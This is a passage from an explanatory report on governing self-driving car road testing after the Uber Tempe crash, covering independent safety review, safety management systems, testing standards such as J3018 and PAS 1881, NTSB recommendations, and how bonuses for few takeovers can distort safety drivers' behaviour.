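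Independent review is most valuable when a team wants to release a new software version or remove the safety driver. In the earlier example, a manager with a $500,000 launch bonus had a financial reason to go ahead unless the chance of a serious crash exceeded 25%. A reviewer without the bonus doesn't have that reason, but is biased toward caution, because people will blame them for a crash they allowed but rarely for an unnecessary delay. That bias is reasonable in a test programme on public roads, but it can delay fixes as well as launches.

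A safety department can be independent in name only if it relies on the developers for its data, or if it can object to a release but not block it. The NTSB does not say whether Uber's new department could block a release. A company could make the department's independence easier to check by setting down the release criteria in advance and recording who waived any of them. Part of this is in the UK government's code, under which companies should determine when they have done enough simulation and track testing to move to public roads, and keep an audit trail of the evidence.

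Uber also began building a safety management system, the formal set of policies, risk assessments, checks and training that airlines use. The NTSB lists four parts:

- safety policy, which sets out methods and responsibilities
- risk management, which decides what controls the company needs
- safety assurance, which checks whether those controls work
- safety promotion, which covers training and communication.

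Uber expected full implementation to take until about 2024, but it sold the self-driving unit to another developer, Aurora, well before then.

The NTSB thought the organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, because Uber had lacked or neglected all four parts of such a system, and the resulting gaps, such as the failure to check on drivers, contributed to the crash. This is a good argument that Uber needed the system, but it doesn't show how much the system would reduce accidents. That requires a comparison with companies that don't have one.

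Such comparisons are easy to get wrong. Suppose a fleet averages two crashes a year and introduces a safety management system after a bad year with five. Even if the system has no effect, crashes will fall by 60% on average the next year, because the bad year was unusual. Companies also tend to change their software, crews and managers at the same time, as Uber did, and careful companies may be more likely to adopt the system. A better test would phase the system in at randomly chosen depots, like the mileage-bonus experiment, and track braking margins as well as crashes.

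The system can easily turn into paperwork, since documents are the easiest part to produce and inspect. Most crews in the water-utility study completed checklists that included items they thought were impossible to follow. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had a drug-testing policy but applied it only sporadically. Safety assurance should catch this, provided someone watches the work rather than auditing the forms.

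### What the testing standards cover

The main American guidance on road testing is J3018, from the engineering body SAE International. According to the NTSB, the first edition, from 2015, covered driver training and oversight, test routes, stages of software development and ways to disengage the system, but set no performance criteria. The current edition, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), applies only to tests with a safety driver in the car and explicitly excludes remote driving.

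AVSC uses the 2019 edition of J3018 to define a safety driver as someone who can respond to unexpected behaviour by using controls in the car to brake, accelerate, steer and select a gear. Tesla's safety monitors in Austin would not have qualified, because they sat in the passenger seat and could only stop the car or make it pull over.

In 2019, when UL 4600 was still a draft, the NTSB described it as a way to build a safety case for finished Level 4 and Level 5 systems. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that something is safe enough. The NTSB did not expect the standard to contain comprehensive guidance on testing, so a company could follow it closely and still manage its safety drivers badly.

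Britain has separate documents for safety drivers and for trials as a whole. BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (PAS 1884, 2021) is a guide to safety drivers' responsibilities, skills and training, and to how companies should monitor them. It does not cover operators who can't see the vehicle directly, and BSI says it is not a certification scheme. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (PAS 1881, 2026) is a specification that requires a safety case, a safety management system, and assurance that drivers can override the software in emergencies and in "proactive takeovers". BSI therefore treats early takeovers as a normal part of testing, which is helpful, but this requirement covers only the car's controls and does not address the driver's incentives.

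The UK government's code gives the company another incentive, because failing to follow it may count in a legal case. The government updated the code on 24 June 2026 to simplify and clarify the requirements for safety drivers (Department for Transport, *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public*, 2019).

Neither AVSC's practice nor the 2023 version of the UK code mentions pay or addresses whether managers may count takeovers against drivers, so a company could reward its crews for few takeovers without violating either document. AVSC recommends recording every unplanned intervention and its outcome, but a company could use those records to rank drivers as well as to replay events.

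It is hard to tell which companies follow the guidance. Roads & Bridges' *AV Safety Consortium releases best practices for operator training, oversight* (2019) reported that all AVSC members would support the safety-driver practice in their operations, and AVSC announced in February 2023 that Uber and Waymo had joined. Membership suggests a commitment to the practice, but AVSC calls its use "entirely voluntary", and a pledge from 2019 is weak evidence of what a member's supervisors tell drivers in 2026. An outside audit is better evidence. The certification company TÜV SÜD audited the developer Argo AI's procedures for test drivers in 2021, but Argo shut down the following year. Even a thorough audit of written procedures could miss a supervisor who tells drivers they took over too soon.

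### What investigators recommended after Tempe

Three weeks after adopting its accident report, the NTSB (2019) issued six recommendations. It wanted NHTSA to require every company testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and to evaluate these assessments continuously, including whether the company monitored its drivers' attention adequately. It asked Arizona to require developers to submit an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive drivers, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit. It asked the association of state motor-vehicle agencies to encourage other states to do the same. Finally, it asked Uber to complete its safety management system.

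Voluntary self-assessments had not achieved much. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one to NHTSA, while 62 held permits to test in California. The documents varied widely in detail and NHTSA did not evaluate them, so a company could satisfy the policy with a promotional brochure. Pennsylvania's experience suggests that outside review can achieve more, although it doesn't prove that testing became safer. The state's application was also voluntary, but all six developers there applied, and the state reviewed their plans and required each to supply more information before it granted a permit.

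Uber responded to the criticism by updating its voluntary assessment in August 2020 and pledging to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). The following year, NHTSA had still not done what the NTSB wanted. In its *Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB again called for performance standards on driver engagement and a requirement that developers provide safety-critical information about test systems for evaluation.

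None of the six recommendations mentions bonuses, mileage targets or takeover counts. Arizona could ask about them in the application that the NTSB proposed, by requiring each developer to describe what its safety drivers and their managers earn bonuses for and what happens to a driver after a needless takeover.
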